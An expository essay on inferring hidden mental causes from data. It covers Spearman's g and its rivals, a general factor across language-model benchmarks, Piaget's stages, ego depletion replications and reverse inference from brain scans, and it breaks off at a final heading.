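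Thomson first made the point with dice. In *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (Thomson, 1916), the score on each of ten imaginary tests was the total of a particular set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test and 36 towards several, but none towards more than five. One test used 20 dice and another 21, with five in common, so their expected correlation was 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. Thomson and his students threw all the dice once for each of 36 imaginary boys. They applied Spearman's own check for a general factor, which should be close to 1 if such a factor exists. The average was 1.04.

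Spearman objected that Thomson had planned which dice went with which tests. But Thomson's example still showed that the check could indicate a general factor where there was none. Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction, since the same correlations would arise if it were real.

### Is Thomson's model really an alternative?

In *A Gaggle of g's*, Tredoux (2025) defends Spearman by arguing that Thomson assumed the general ability he claimed to do without. Every element in Thomson's random model can help with any test, so each is already a small piece of general ability. Tredoux adds that Thomson didn't explain why one test draws on more elements than another, and that hard problems usually have steps that depend on one another, so something must organise the work, whereas Thomson's elements only add up.

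The last two objections are good, and Thomson never offered a theory of how the elements solve a problem. The first is less damaging than it seems, because a pool of 10,000 unrelated elements is "general" only as a collection, and someone could be strong on some elements and weak on others. If *g* is a single quantity, such as the speed of nerve signals, a drug that raised it should improve every test in proportion to that test's loading on *g*. In Thomson's model, improving one element would slightly improve the tests that use it and have no effect on other tests.

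Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn revived the model in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (2009). "Bonds" was Thomson's later word for the elements. In *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary worked out how to fit the model to test scores. They concluded that it and Spearman's model are "statistically indistinguishable", even though the two imply very different things about the brain. The explanation is therefore not identifiable from the correlations.

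### Mutualism and process overlap

Thomson's elements stay the same and never affect each other. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities become correlated because they help each other grow. A child who knows more words can follow more explanations and so learns to reason better, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. Their mutualism model borrows its equation from the ecology of species that benefit one another:

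dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here *xᵢ* is the current level of ability *i*, *aᵢ* is its growth rate, *Kᵢ* is the level it would reach on its own, and *Mᵢⱼ* is how much ability *j* helps it. The sum runs over all the other abilities. Growth stops when *xᵢ* = *Kᵢ* + Σⱼ *Mᵢⱼxⱼ*, so each ability ends up at *Kᵢ* plus the help it gets from the others.

If two abilities help each other with a strength of 0.2, a child with limits of 10 and 10 ends up at 12.5 on both. A second child, with limits of 10 and 15, ends up at about 13.5 and 17.7, and so is better at the first ability too, despite having the same limit for it. If the two limits are unrelated across children and vary equally, the final abilities correlate at 2 × 0.2/(1 + 0.2²), or about 0.38. When many abilities all help each other equally, a single factor fits the final correlations exactly. That factor corresponds to nothing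 in the child apart from the abilities and the help they give each other.

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is closer to Thomson's model. It proposes that each test draws on several processes, and that different tests draw on overlapping sets. Some processes are specific to a kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others are executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, and many more tests need them. Tests of reasoning with unfamiliar material rely most on executive processes, which would explain why these tests tend to have high loadings.

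The processes also combine differently from Thomson's elements. Strength in one kind of process cannot make up for weakness in another, so the chances of success multiply. If someone's executive processes suffice for 30% of the items on a spatial test, and their spatial skills suffice for all of them, they will solve about 30%. Executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck. Kovacs and Conway infer that test scores should correlate more strongly among people who score low, because the same weakness limits them across tests. Some studies have found this pattern, which Spearman's equation does not predict because its loadings are the same for everyone.

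### The case for a real common cause

Krakauer reviews studies that find the positive manifold across many populations and sets of tests, and something like it in mice. Other evidence also supports psychological *g*, which predicts success at work, educational attainment and health. General factors obtained from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95, as expected if each set imperfectly measures the same thing. In 2021 Javier de la Fuente and colleagues reported that a single genetic factor accounted for an average of 58% of the genetic variation in seven cognitive tests.

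The rival accounts would also predict most of this. In Thomson's model, two large sets of tests draw on almost the same pool. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.49, the total scores on two sets of 20 will correlate at 0.95. Jobs and exams also draw on the pool, so the scores would predict success at them. Genes that affect executive processes, or one ability that helps the others grow, would affect scores on many tests.

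Very simple tasks are harder for Thomson to explain. Telling two tones apart should need few elements, so it should correlate only weakly with anything else. But Spearman estimated that, after correcting for measurement error, it correlated at 0.94 with general intelligence. In Thomson's model, the task would then use 0.94², or 88%, of the elements in the mind, which is hard to believe. Spearman's figure is unreliable because it came from 22 pupils and needed a large correction, but the argument does not depend on it alone. Eysenck (1987) compared Thomson's theory with studies of reaction time and of the brain's electrical responses to simple stimuli and, according to Tredoux, found the theory unlikely. Process overlap theory can explain such correlations more easily, because even a dull, simple task requires sustained attention.

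In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi suggests one way better data might separate the accounts. If one factor produces all the scores apart from noise, people's true scores must lie along a line, however many tests there are, whereas in Thomson's model they can lie anywhere if there are more elements than tests. But a lasting talent for one particular test would also move people off the line, and Spearman's theory allows such talents.

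Changes over time are more informative. If abilities help each other, as mutualism claims, children who start with larger vocabularies should later gain more in reasoning, and children who start with better reasoning should later gain more in vocabulary. Rogier Kievit and colleagues reported this pattern in 2017 in 785 adolescents and young adults whom they tested twice, although an unmeasured influence such as good schooling could also have produced it. A stronger test would be an experiment that trains one ability for a long time and checks whether untrained abilities grow afterwards, as mutualism predicts, or whether only closely related tests improve. An intervention that improved all tests at once, each in proportion to its loading, would favour a common cause.

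### One factor across language models

Factor analysis needs only a table of scores, so the rows can be language models instead of people, and the columns can be benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing models. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analyzed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. One factor explained 75% of the variance, a larger share than in people, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They conclude that many benchmarks measure the same underlying construct. This does not follow, because tests can also produce a single factor by overlapping in pairs, as Thomson showed with dice.

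Krakauer studied how the factor, which he calls *G*, has changed. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had results on all five of his main benchmarks: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. *G* explained 90% of the variance in scores, partly because newer models are better at everything. After he removed the trend over time, *G* explained 77%.

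He also analysed separate periods, within which the trend matters less. *G* explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers taking different approaches, such as training some models especially for code. A second factor seemed to emerge when models that reason at length before answering arrived in late 2024, but only four of them had enough scores. No second factor passed his statistical test in any period he could test.

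Each period contains only seven models, and the fall could simply reflect the rise in the average score from 59% to 80%, which leaves less room for models to differ in general ability. Suppose general differences account for 92 units of variance and everything else for 8. If general differences shrink to 27 units and the rest stays the same, *G*'s share falls from 92% to 27/35, or 77%, without any model becoming more specialised.

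After Krakauer subtracted *G* from the scores, competition mathematics and science were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school arithmetic and programming (0.53). But 7 of the 10 correlations became negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He takes the negative correlations to mean that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but the subtraction itself produces them. All five benchmarks had nearly equal weight in *G*, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that is above its average on some benchmarks must then be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to about −1/4, very close to the value he found. The negative average is therefore not evidence of a trade-off, though the two positive correlations may reflect real relationships.

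Adding one model, DeepSeek V3, to the analysis also shifted the weights of the benchmarks in *G*. Krakauer describes this as a "rotation" in what general intelligence means for these systems. Removing the same model from the full set shifts the weights by nearly as much, so the result mostly reflects how unusual that model's scores were.

### What could produce the factor

Scale is an obvious candidate explanation. Larger models have more parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and they tend to do better on most tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed 4,395 models on 19 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after he controlled for the number of parameters. Size therefore explains part of the pattern but leaves much of it unexplained.

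Kearns goes further and calls the general factor a proxy for size. In an ordinary factor analysis, the largest factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. In his model, which includes size, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But his model also changes the scale of the scores, to allow for guessing and for slower gains near the top. When he changed the scale and left size out, the shares were 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of scale was therefore enough to break up the dominant factor, so we can learn little about size from the comparison.

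Models also learn from much of the same text. A developer who collects more text, or filters it better, is likely to improve a model's knowledge of history, chemistry and programming together. Thomson's account fits this case well. If training gives a model thousands of separate pieces of knowledge and skill, and each benchmark draws on many of them, a general factor will appear among models that have learned different amounts.

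The choice of benchmarks is another possible source of the general factor. In Kearns's data, a task about penguins in a table and one about coloured objects, which both require a model to look up properties in a list, correlated at 0.93. Understanding sports and working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11. A set of benchmarks with many tasks as similar as the first two will produce a stronger factor. Krakauer points out that developers also know which benchmarks people watch and try to do well on all of them. Research on human intelligence has no close equivalent to this.

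Researchers could separate these causes by experiment far more easily in language models than in people. They could train models of several sizes on the same text, then train models of one size on different amounts and kinds of text, and see how the correlations change. They cannot separate the causes by comparing models that companies have released, because a company that builds a larger model usually changes its training data as well.

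### A factor describes differences between systems

These analyses all use benchmark scores, without examining the models' internals. Each model has one row of scores, and calculating a correlation between benchmarks requires scores from more than one model. The factor summarises how scores differ between models. Likewise, *g* describes how scores vary together across people, a pattern that can't be found in one person's results.

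A general part could exist without producing a general factor. Suppose that everyone had an identical reasoning organ and needed it for every test. Removing it would ruin all their scores, but it would contribute nothing to the differences between people, so factor analysis would not detect it. A general factor could also arise without a general part. Hospitals with larger budgets may have better surgeons, cleaner wards and shorter queues. A factor analysis of hospitals would then find a general factor with a real common cause, the budget, even though no single department produces the overall quality. The amount of computing used to train a language model could be a common cause of this kind, because it affects everything the model does but is not one of the model's parts.

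Systems can also get similar scores in different ways. Haznitrama and colleagues gave people and ten language models a game in which they search boxes for hidden tokens. People scored almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves, and a little worse when they had to remember them. The models always had the record, yet several did very badly when the boxes appeared only as an image. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1 when a text description accompanied the image. A person and a model could both score 0.9, with the person losing points by forgetting moves and the model by misreading the image.

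Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that evaluating models doesn't require positing an inner trait. They define a model's generality as its average performance over a range of tasks. The view they call realism adds that performance on each task *t* equals gₜ(I), where *I* is some inner property of the model and *gₜ* turns it into a score. As it stands, this addition is as empty as the dormitive virtue, because *I* could be a list of the model's abilities at every task.

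Ablation could test the claim that *I* is a particular part of a model, but a fall in every benchmark score would not be enough to establish it. Destroying the part that takes in the text would also lower every score, and nobody would call that part the model's general intelligence. A better candidate would be a part that differs between strong and weak models, and whose activity, when copied from a strong model into a weak one, improves the weak model on every benchmark. A general factor is equally compatible with a model that has no such part, in which different neurons matter for different subjects, provided that whatever improves one group of neurons usually improves the others.

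## Piaget's logical structures and the self-control resource

Spearman inferred a single inner cause from differences between people. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget (1896–1980) inferred one from how children's reasoning changes with age, and the American psychologist Roy Baumeister inferred one from how self-control seems to weaken with use. Neither Piaget nor Baumeister said where in the brain his structure was, so psychologists could not test for it by studying brain lesions and had to rely almost entirely on behaviour.

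### The counters and the snail

In one of Piaget's best-known tasks, the experimenter sets out a row of six counters and asks a child to make another row with the same number. Many five-year-olds can do this by placing one counter opposite each of the experimenter's, and they agree that the rows are equal. The experimenter then spreads out one row while the child watches, and asks whether the rows still have the same number or one has more. Many of these five-year-olds now say the longer row has more. A seven-year-old usually says the rows are still equal, and explains that nobody has added any counters or that one could push them back together.

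Piaget called this understanding conservation, and he also tested it with clay that changes shape and water poured into a narrower glass. In his classification tasks, a child might see seven roses and three tulips and have to say whether there are more roses or more flowers. Younger children tend to answer "roses", apparently because they compare the roses with the tulips. In seriation tasks, children arrange sticks in order of length.

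Piaget proposed that a single logical structure, which he called a *structure d'ensemble* (structure of the whole), organises all of a child's reasoning at a given stage. In the concrete-operational stage, from about 7 to 11, children can carry out an action in thought and reverse it. For example, they can imagine spreading counters out and pushing them back together, or adding tulips to roses to make a group of flowers and then taking the tulips away. In the formal-operational stage that follows, adolescents can combine two kinds of reversal in one system.

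Piaget described these structures in the language of algebra. Brainerd (1978), in *The stage question in cognitive-developmental theory*, works through an example in which a snail crawls along a board while the board slides along a table. Each can move in either direction, and the child has to work out how far the snail gets relative to the table. There are four possible changes to the system:

- *I*: leave both directions as they are
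- *N*: reverse the snail
- *R*: reverse the board
- *C*: reverse both

Making the same change twice has no overall effect, and making any two of *N*, *R* and *C* in succession has the same effect as making the third. Mathematicians call a set of operations with these rules a Klein four-group. Piaget found that children did not solve the snail problem, or others with the same structure, until about adolescence. He concluded that the group was a structure of adolescent thought.

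### Abilities that appear years apart

Children pass different concrete-operational tasks years apart, although a child should pass them all soon after acquiring the structure they depend on, if there is only one. According to Brainerd, children conserve number and length early, quantity somewhat later and area very late. Many can put things in order before the stage is supposed to begin, while many cannot answer questions like the one about roses and flowers until it is supposed to be over. Piaget himself found that children conserve the quantity of clay before its weight, and its weight before its volume. By the usual estimates, they conserve weight at about age eight and volume at about twelve.

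Piaget called this kind of gap a horizontal *décalage* (French for a lag or shift) and suggested that some materials resist a child's reasoning more than others. He may have been right, but unless someone can predict how much a material will resist, calling the gap a *décalage* only restates that the ability came late. The theory is then compatible both with abilities that appear together and with abilities that appear four years apart.

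Evidence that abilities do appear together was often weak. In a reply printed with Brainerd's article, the psychologist Kurt Fischer complained that researchers relied on correlations between tasks in groups of children of different ages. Any two things that increase with age will correlate in such a group. Among 60 children aged two to seven, Fischer and two colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between skill at classification and shoe size. A better test is to follow individual children and see whether they acquire two skills at the same time, and Fischer reported that they rarely do. Gelman and Baillargeon (1983) reviewed the experiments and accepted that thinking involves structures of some kind, but they too doubted that there are broad stages, each with its own structure.

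### Do stages explain anything?

Brainerd's main objection was that Piaget's stages describe behaviour without explaining it. To explain behaviour, he argued, a theory of stages must describe some behaviour that changes with age, propose causes of the change, and provide a way to measure those causes separately from the behaviour. A five-stage account of how salamander embryos learn to swim meets these requirements, because biologists can observe changes in the embryo's nervous system as well as its movements. The psychoanalytic claim that a baby sucks his thumb because he is in the "oral stage" does not. Piaget's stages also fail, because the only evidence that a child has a concrete-operational structure is that the child passes concrete-operational tasks. In MacCorquodale and Meehl's terms, Piaget presented his structures as hypothetical constructs, meaning real but unobserved entities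 or processes, but his evidence supported them only as intervening variables, meaning summaries of observed behaviour.

Piaget had other evidence, mainly that children everywhere go through the stages in the same order. Brainerd replied that the order is often built into the tests. Children learn to add before they learn to multiply because multiplying is repeated addition, which explains the order without a theory of stages. Likewise, a child must be able to match two rows before understanding that the matched rows stay equal.

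He also argued that the four-group is not special to adolescence. In the counters task, each of the two rows can be lengthened or shortened, which gives the same four changes as the snail and the board, yet children solve it years earlier. Thomas Berndt replied that a child needs only one kind of reversal to solve the counters task, such as imagining the counters pushed back together. This is a good answer, but it also weakens Piaget's argument, because if a task can have the structure of a four-group without the child using one, then success with the snail does not show that adolescents use one.

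Robert Ennis, a philosopher of education, thought that Brainerd was asking too much, because scientists had used atoms and genes to explain things before they could measure either independently. Brainerd answered that atoms and genes had specific properties that better instruments might one day detect, but nobody could say which properties of a Piagetian structure an instrument should detect. Fischer thought that Piaget's theory does explain behaviour but that some of its explanations are false, and the uneven ages support this view.

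Annette Karmiloff-Smith, who worked in Geneva, used an experiment on balance to defend the idea that thinking changes in kind. Seven-year-olds and twelve-year-olds can both learn to balance a beam by multiplying each weight by its distance from the pivot, even when the pivot is off-centre. The experimenter then asks them to add two more weights to the balanced beam. The seven-year-olds add an equal weight at each end, which tips it, and the twelve-year-olds do not. The new task showed that the two groups had produced the same behaviour with different understanding. This is the kind of evidence Brainerd wanted, although it supports a difference in how children understand balance, not a structure that governs all their reasoning.

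Brainerd went on to argue that data could never settle the order in which abilities appear. Suppose that a proportion *P* of children have an ability, that a child without it passes the test with probability *f*, and that a child with it fails with probability *m*. The proportion who pass is then

P + (1 − P)f − Pm

If half of all children have each of two abilities, 60% will pass a test of the first that is easy to guess (*f* = 0.2, *m* = 0), while 40% will pass a strict test of the second (*f* = 0, *m* = 0.2). The first ability will wrongly seem to develop earlier. This problem is real, but Brainerd's conclusion is too pessimistic, because researchers can ask several questions about each ability and estimate both kinds of error from the pattern of answers, provided that mistakes on different questions are independent.

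### Capacity in place of logic

Neo-Piagetian theorists kept a general limit on children's thinking but replaced the logical structure with something they could measure. In 1970 Juan Pascual-Leone, a former student of Piaget's, proposed that the limit is the number of things a child can keep in mind at once. He estimated that this number grows from one at age three or four to seven at fifteen or sixteen. To measure it, he taught children a separate response to each of several features, such as clapping for red, and then showed them figures that combined the features. The number of correct responses to a combination indicated the child's capacity without any test of conservation or logic.

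This also makes décalage predictable. If conserving volume requires a child to keep more in mind than conserving weight, children should learn to do it later, and a child's measured capacity should predict when. Experimenters can also manipulate capacity. Robbie Case and colleagues reported in 1982 that adults who had to count in unfamiliar made-up words counted about as slowly as six-year-olds and remembered about as many of the totals. This suggests that older children may remember more because they process things faster rather than because they have a larger store.

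The old circularity can return, however, if a theorist sees that children pass a task at nine and only then decides that it requires four units instead of three. Fischer noted in 1978 that researchers had no agreed method for working out which skills a task involves. A capacity theory can therefore be properly tested only if its supporters analyse the task before they know at what age children pass it. Dawson-Tunik, Fischer and Stein later argued in *Do Stages Belong at the Center of Developmental Theory?* that stages are useful for describing development, but that a theory needs principles that explain and predict it.

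### Willpower as a limited supply

In 1998 Baumeister and colleagues seated hungry students in a room that smelled of freshly baked chocolate cookies. They let some eat the cookies and told others to eat only radishes. After about five minutes, everyone tried to solve geometric puzzles, not knowing that they had no solution. The radish-eaters gave up after about 8 minutes on average, the cookie-eaters after about 19, and a third group, who had seen no food, after about 21. Baumeister concluded that resisting the cookies had used up some of a limited resource that all acts of self-control draw on. He called the resulting state ego depletion.

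Hundreds of experiments used the same two-task design. One group did a first task that demanded self-control, another did an easier version, and then both did the same second task. Researchers usually state the result as *d*, the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. An early meta-analysis of 198 such comparisons found an average *d* of 0.62. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the group that did the harder first task would do worse on the second task than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

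Published experiments can give a misleading average, because researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that works. *Cognitive Reserve?* reports that the effect disappeared when Evan Carter and Michael McCullough corrected the same data for this bias. Small studies have to find large effects to look convincing, and their method uses this to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. Such corrections depend on assumptions about which studies are missing, so the better remedy was to run new experiments and publish them whatever the result.

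### The large replications

In the first of these, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), 23 laboratories tested 2,141 people with the same computer tasks. "Preregistered" means the researchers published their analysis plan in advance. The effect was 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15. Baumeister and his colleague Kathleen Vohs objected that few earlier studies had used the first task. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* granted the point but doubted that the two would have questioned the task if the results had been positive.

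Vohs then led a replication designed to avoid this dispute, *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021). Experts on depletion proposed tasks, and the participating laboratories rated them before anyone collected data. Each of the 36 laboratories used one of two procedures, and together they tested 3,531 people. In the first procedure, people crossed out every letter "e" on a page. On a second page, one group continued as before, while the other had to follow new rules based on nearby vowels. Everyone then worked on tracing puzzles, most of them impossible, for as long as they liked up to 20 minutes. In the second procedure, people spent five minutes writing about a recent trip, and one group had to avoid every word containing "a" or "n". Everyone then answered questions that call for careful estimation, such as how many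 seeds there are in a watermelon.

In a third project, *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), participants first did the Stroop task, naming the ink colour of words that spelled a different colour. They then had to look away from a sudden flash.

| First task | Second task | Laboratories | People analysed | Effect (*d*) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter "e" on a computer (2016) | Computer test with distractions | 23 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
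| Letter "e" on paper (2021) | Tracing puzzles | 20 | 1,216 | 0.12 |
| Writing without "a" or "n" (2021) | Estimation | 16 | 1,245 | 0.01 |
| Stroop (2021) | Looking away from a flash | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 |

Only the Stroop result was statistically significant, and it rose to 0.16 when the researchers excluded people who may have answered at random. Vohs and colleagues found a combined effect of 0.06, which means that a depleted person does worse than one who isn't about 52% of the time. They had planned to compare no effect with an expected effect of about 0.30, and their data were 4.4 times as probable with no effect as with the expected effect.

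The planned analysis left out 30% of participants, for reasons such as making too many mistakes on the first task or using a phone. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. Depleted participants also gave up on the puzzles 27 seconds sooner, out of about 17 minutes. These results are compatible with a small effect, but not with one nearly as large as Baumeister first reported, which was 8 minutes versus 19.

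### How the defenders reply

One defence is that the first tasks were too weak. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) recommends longer and stronger ones that are sure to cause fatigue. People in the study by Vohs and colleagues who reported more fatigue did show a larger effect. But they rated their fatigue after the second task, so those who had given up early may have remembered the first task as more tiring. The writing task also counts against this defence. People rated its hard version more than three standard deviations more difficult and effortful than its easy one, yet it had almost no effect on what they did next. If the five-minute radish task was enough in 1998, five minutes of very difficult writing should have been enough too.

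Defenders have also changed the theory. Baumeister and Vohs (2016) wrote that their model needed updating, and the newer version holds that people conserve the resource before it runs out. *Self-control and limited willpower* describes the effect's replicability as "well established", and Baumeister, in *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, counts it among social psychology's most replicated findings. *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* offers some support, citing preregistered experiments outside the multi-laboratory projects that found significant effects, though smaller than expected. The large replications do not rule out a small effect after brief tasks, and they did not test whether hours of demanding work have a larger one.

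Even a large effect would not establish that there is a resource, because people might do worse on a second task after losing interest in making an effort. Mlynski, Roth and colleagues tested a shift in motivation as an explanation in *Self-Control Following Prior Exertion*. Vohs and colleagues found no difference in how motivated their two groups said they were, but they also found almost no depletion for motivation to explain.

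### Making an unseen part testable

To tell whether people have depleted a resource or just lost interest, psychologists need a way to measure the resource independently of self-control. Some definitions make this impossible. *A systematic review of ego depletion phenomenon in group-based hierarchical relations* defines "self-resources" as the psychological capacities that enable self-regulation and self-control, which makes them another dormitive virtue. Baumeister's group did better by proposing that the resource was glucose, which can be measured in the blood. Meta-analyses have since cast doubt on the link, but the proposal was useful because it could be tested.

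A prediction must also specify what result would count as failure. Depletion researchers could assign people to the two groups at random and state in advance how large an effect they expected. Nobody can assign a logical structure to a child at random, but Piaget's followers could still have predicted, for example, that at least 80% of children would start to conserve weight and volume no more than six months apart. Without such a figure, they could describe a gap of any length as a décalage.

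Both theories gained exceptions as contrary results came in, much as phrenology did when phrenologists let one organ offset another. An exception does no harm if it leads to a new prediction that someone then tests. In 2010 Veronika Job, Carol Dweck and Gregory Walton reported that only people who believe willpower is limited show depletion. Their finding could have explained why some experiments failed, and it was easy to check. Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023), in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, note that the original study had only 60 participants and shaky statistics. Vohs and colleagues measured the same belief and found that it made no significant difference. Miyake and Carruth (2023), in *On the robustness and replicability of the moderating influence of willpower mindset*, call the evidence that this belief affects depletion "weak at best".

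The claim that people conserve their willpower also needs more specific predictions. As it stands, it can explain both a poor performance on the second task, because people were conserving willpower, and a good one, because they decided to use it. It would become testable if its supporters said when people conserve willpower and when they use it. They might predict, for instance, that people who expect a demanding third task will do worse on the second, and that a large enough reward for the second task will remove this difference.

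## Reading mental functions off brain scans

Piaget and Baumeister posited inner structures that nobody could observe independently of behaviour. Brain scanners seem to solve this problem, because they show where the brain is active while a person is thinking. Researchers use functional MRI and positron emission tomography (PET), which tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer. But the whole brain is active all the time, so researchers have to compare scans to find the activity that belongs to one mental process.

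### Subtracting one task from another

Suppose a person sees the noun *cake* and says a suitable verb, such as *eat*. The person has to recognise the word, think of a verb and say it. In a comparison task, the person just reads *cake* aloud. Both tasks involve seeing a word and speaking, so if researchers subtract the activity in the reading task from the activity in the verb task, the remainder should come from thinking of a verb. Steven Petersen and colleagues did this experiment with PET in the late 1980s. *The role of left prefrontal cortex in language and memory* (Gabrieli, Poldrack and Desmond, 1998) reports that the remaining activity was mainly in the left inferior frontal gyrus (which contains Broca's area), the cingulate cortex and the right side of the cerebellum. *Under the Mind's Hood* traces the method to older experiments in which psychologists subtracted reaction times to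 estimate how long a mental operation takes.

The subtraction isolates a mental process only if the two tasks differ in nothing else. Thinking of a verb also takes longer than reading a noun, so the frontal activity might reflect effort of any kind. To check this, researchers asked people to judge whether words were abstract or concrete, which requires knowing what the words mean. They compared this with an easier task, judging whether a word was in capitals, and a harder one, judging whether its first letter came before its last in the alphabet. Judging meaning produced more left frontal activity than either comparison task, so difficulty alone cannot explain the result.

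Subtraction also relies on "pure insertion", the assumption that adding a process to a task leaves the other processes unchanged. Karl Friston and colleagues tested this in *The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (1996). They separately varied whether people recognised an object and whether people retrieved a name, which gave four combinations. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the pattern Friston's team found in part of the temporal lobe.

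| Activity in the region | No name retrieved | Name retrieved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No object to recognise | 10 | 10 |
| Object to recognise | 12 | 17 |

Retrieving a name adds no activity in the region when there is no object, but adds 5 units when there is one. Researchers who used only the top row would conclude that the region has nothing to do with names. Those who subtracted the top left cell from the bottom right would get 7 units and might attribute them all to recognising objects. Pure insertion fails here because the two processes interact, and only an experiment with all four combinations can detect that interaction.

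Friston, in *Imaging neuroscience*, explains how researchers could name a brain area after a specialization it doesn't have. Suppose a visual region responds more to words than to made-up strings of letters, and researchers call it the "word-form area". The region might respond to any string of letters, but more strongly when other regions are retrieving a pronunciation. If an experimenter disrupted those regions, the preference for words could disappear.

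### From activity back to the mind

A subtraction starts with a known task and ends with a brain region. Researchers often reason in the other direction too. They see activity in a region that earlier studies linked to some mental process, and conclude that the process is taking place. Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), called this reverse inference. In one of his examples, people punished others who had cheated them in an economic game. This activated their striatum, a region deep in the brain that had been linked to reward, and the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another, the striatum of mother rats was more active when they suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

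The inference is not logically valid, because a region that is active during reward may also be active during something else. It can still provide evidence, in the way that clouds are evidence of rain. If it rains on 20% of days, always from clouds, and 30% of days are cloudy, then the chance of rain on a cloudy day is 0.2/0.3, or 67%. The same rule, Bayes' theorem, applies to scans. Let *L* mean that a task engages language and *A* that a region is active. Then

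P(L given A) = P(A given L) × P(L) / [P(A given L) × P(L) + P(A given not L) × P(not L)]

P(*L*) is the prior, or how likely it seemed before anyone looked at the scan that the task engages language. Poldrack estimated the other quantities from BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 between-task comparisons from 749 published papers. He drew a cube 20 mm wide around a point in Broca's area and counted how many comparisons reported activity inside it.

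| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| No activity in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share with activity | 19.1% | 8.5% |

If the prior is 0.5, activity in the cube raises the probability that the task engages language to 0.191/(0.191 + 0.085), or 0.69. If the prior is 0.2, the probability rises only to 0.36. The strength of the evidence is the ratio of the two shares, 19.1/8.5, which is about 2.3. Statisticians call this ratio the Bayes factor, and by a common convention a value below 3 is weak evidence. The evidence is weak because the cube was also active in 8.5% of the other comparisons. If that share had been only 1%, the ratio would have been 19, and a prior of 0.5 would have risen to 0.95.

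The figure is rough because BrainMap's category of language is broad, and a memory experiment that uses words may engage language without counting as a language study. A comparison between two language tasks also subtracts away whatever they have in common, which may be one reason why 81% of language comparisons showed no activation in the cube. The Bayes factor also varied with the cube's size, from 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide to 1.7 for one 40 mm wide. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher later found that Broca's area contains language tissue right beside tissue for difficult tasks in general. A large cube takes in both, which could explain its lower Bayes factor.

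Poldrack thought researchers could still use reverse inference, and could strengthen it by choosing a task that probably engages the process or by adding evidence from behaviour. He gave the example of Joshua Greene and colleagues, who inferred from scans that moral dilemmas about acts such as pushing a man to his death engage emotion. They also found that people who approved of such acts took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a feeling. In 2009, however, Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the response times and found that a few unusual dilemmas had produced the pattern, which weakened the behavioural support for the inference.

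### One region, many tasks

The frontal region from the verb experiment shows how hard it is to name a region's function. It also becomes active when people judge the meaning of pictures, and even when they look at words without being told to think about their meaning. People tend to remember words better after tasks that activate it. One could call it a region for verbs, meaning, language or memory. Gabrieli and colleagues suggested that people use it to hold meanings in mind while working with them, which would explain why all these tasks activate it. A region that serves many capacities may therefore still do one thing, if someone can find a suitable description of it.

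de Wit and Matheson (2022), in *Context-sensitive computational mechanistic explanation in cognitive neuroscience*, doubt that such descriptions exist for most regions. In one study they review, people watched videos and looked out for either humans or vehicles. Almost everywhere in the cortex, the responses shifted towards whatever the person was looking for. In another, sighted people wore blindfolds and practised braille intensively for five days, after which magnetic pulses to their visual cortex disrupted their sense of touch. Dividing the brain more finely reduces the overlap between tasks but does not remove it. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, even single neurons can serve sensation or movement depending on what the animal is doing.

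These findings show more clearly that a region doesn't respond to a fixed list of stimuli than that it lacks a fixed function. A region that compares what a person sees with what they are looking for would respond to humans in one task and vehicles in the next, but its function would be the same in both. Some regions are also more specialized than others. The language network, for example, is far more selective than Broca's area as a whole.

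Different regions can also perform the same task in different people. Native speakers of Chinese and of English did simple sums equally well with the same numerals, but one group relied on regions near the left-hemisphere language areas and the other on visual and premotor regions. Gabrieli and colleagues describe seven epilepsy patients who judged whether words were abstract or concrete. Four had language mainly in the left hemisphere and three in the right, and in all seven the frontal activity was on the same side as language.

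Even the same person may do a task differently at different times. *The effects of practice on the functional anatomy of task performance* (1998) reports that once people had practised producing verbs for a list of nouns, activity moved from the left frontal, cingulate and cerebellar regions to cortex in and around the insula. They may have searched for a verb at first and later recalled the one they had given before. If so, a map of "verb generation" would mix two different mental processes.

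### Could a scanner expose a wrong list?

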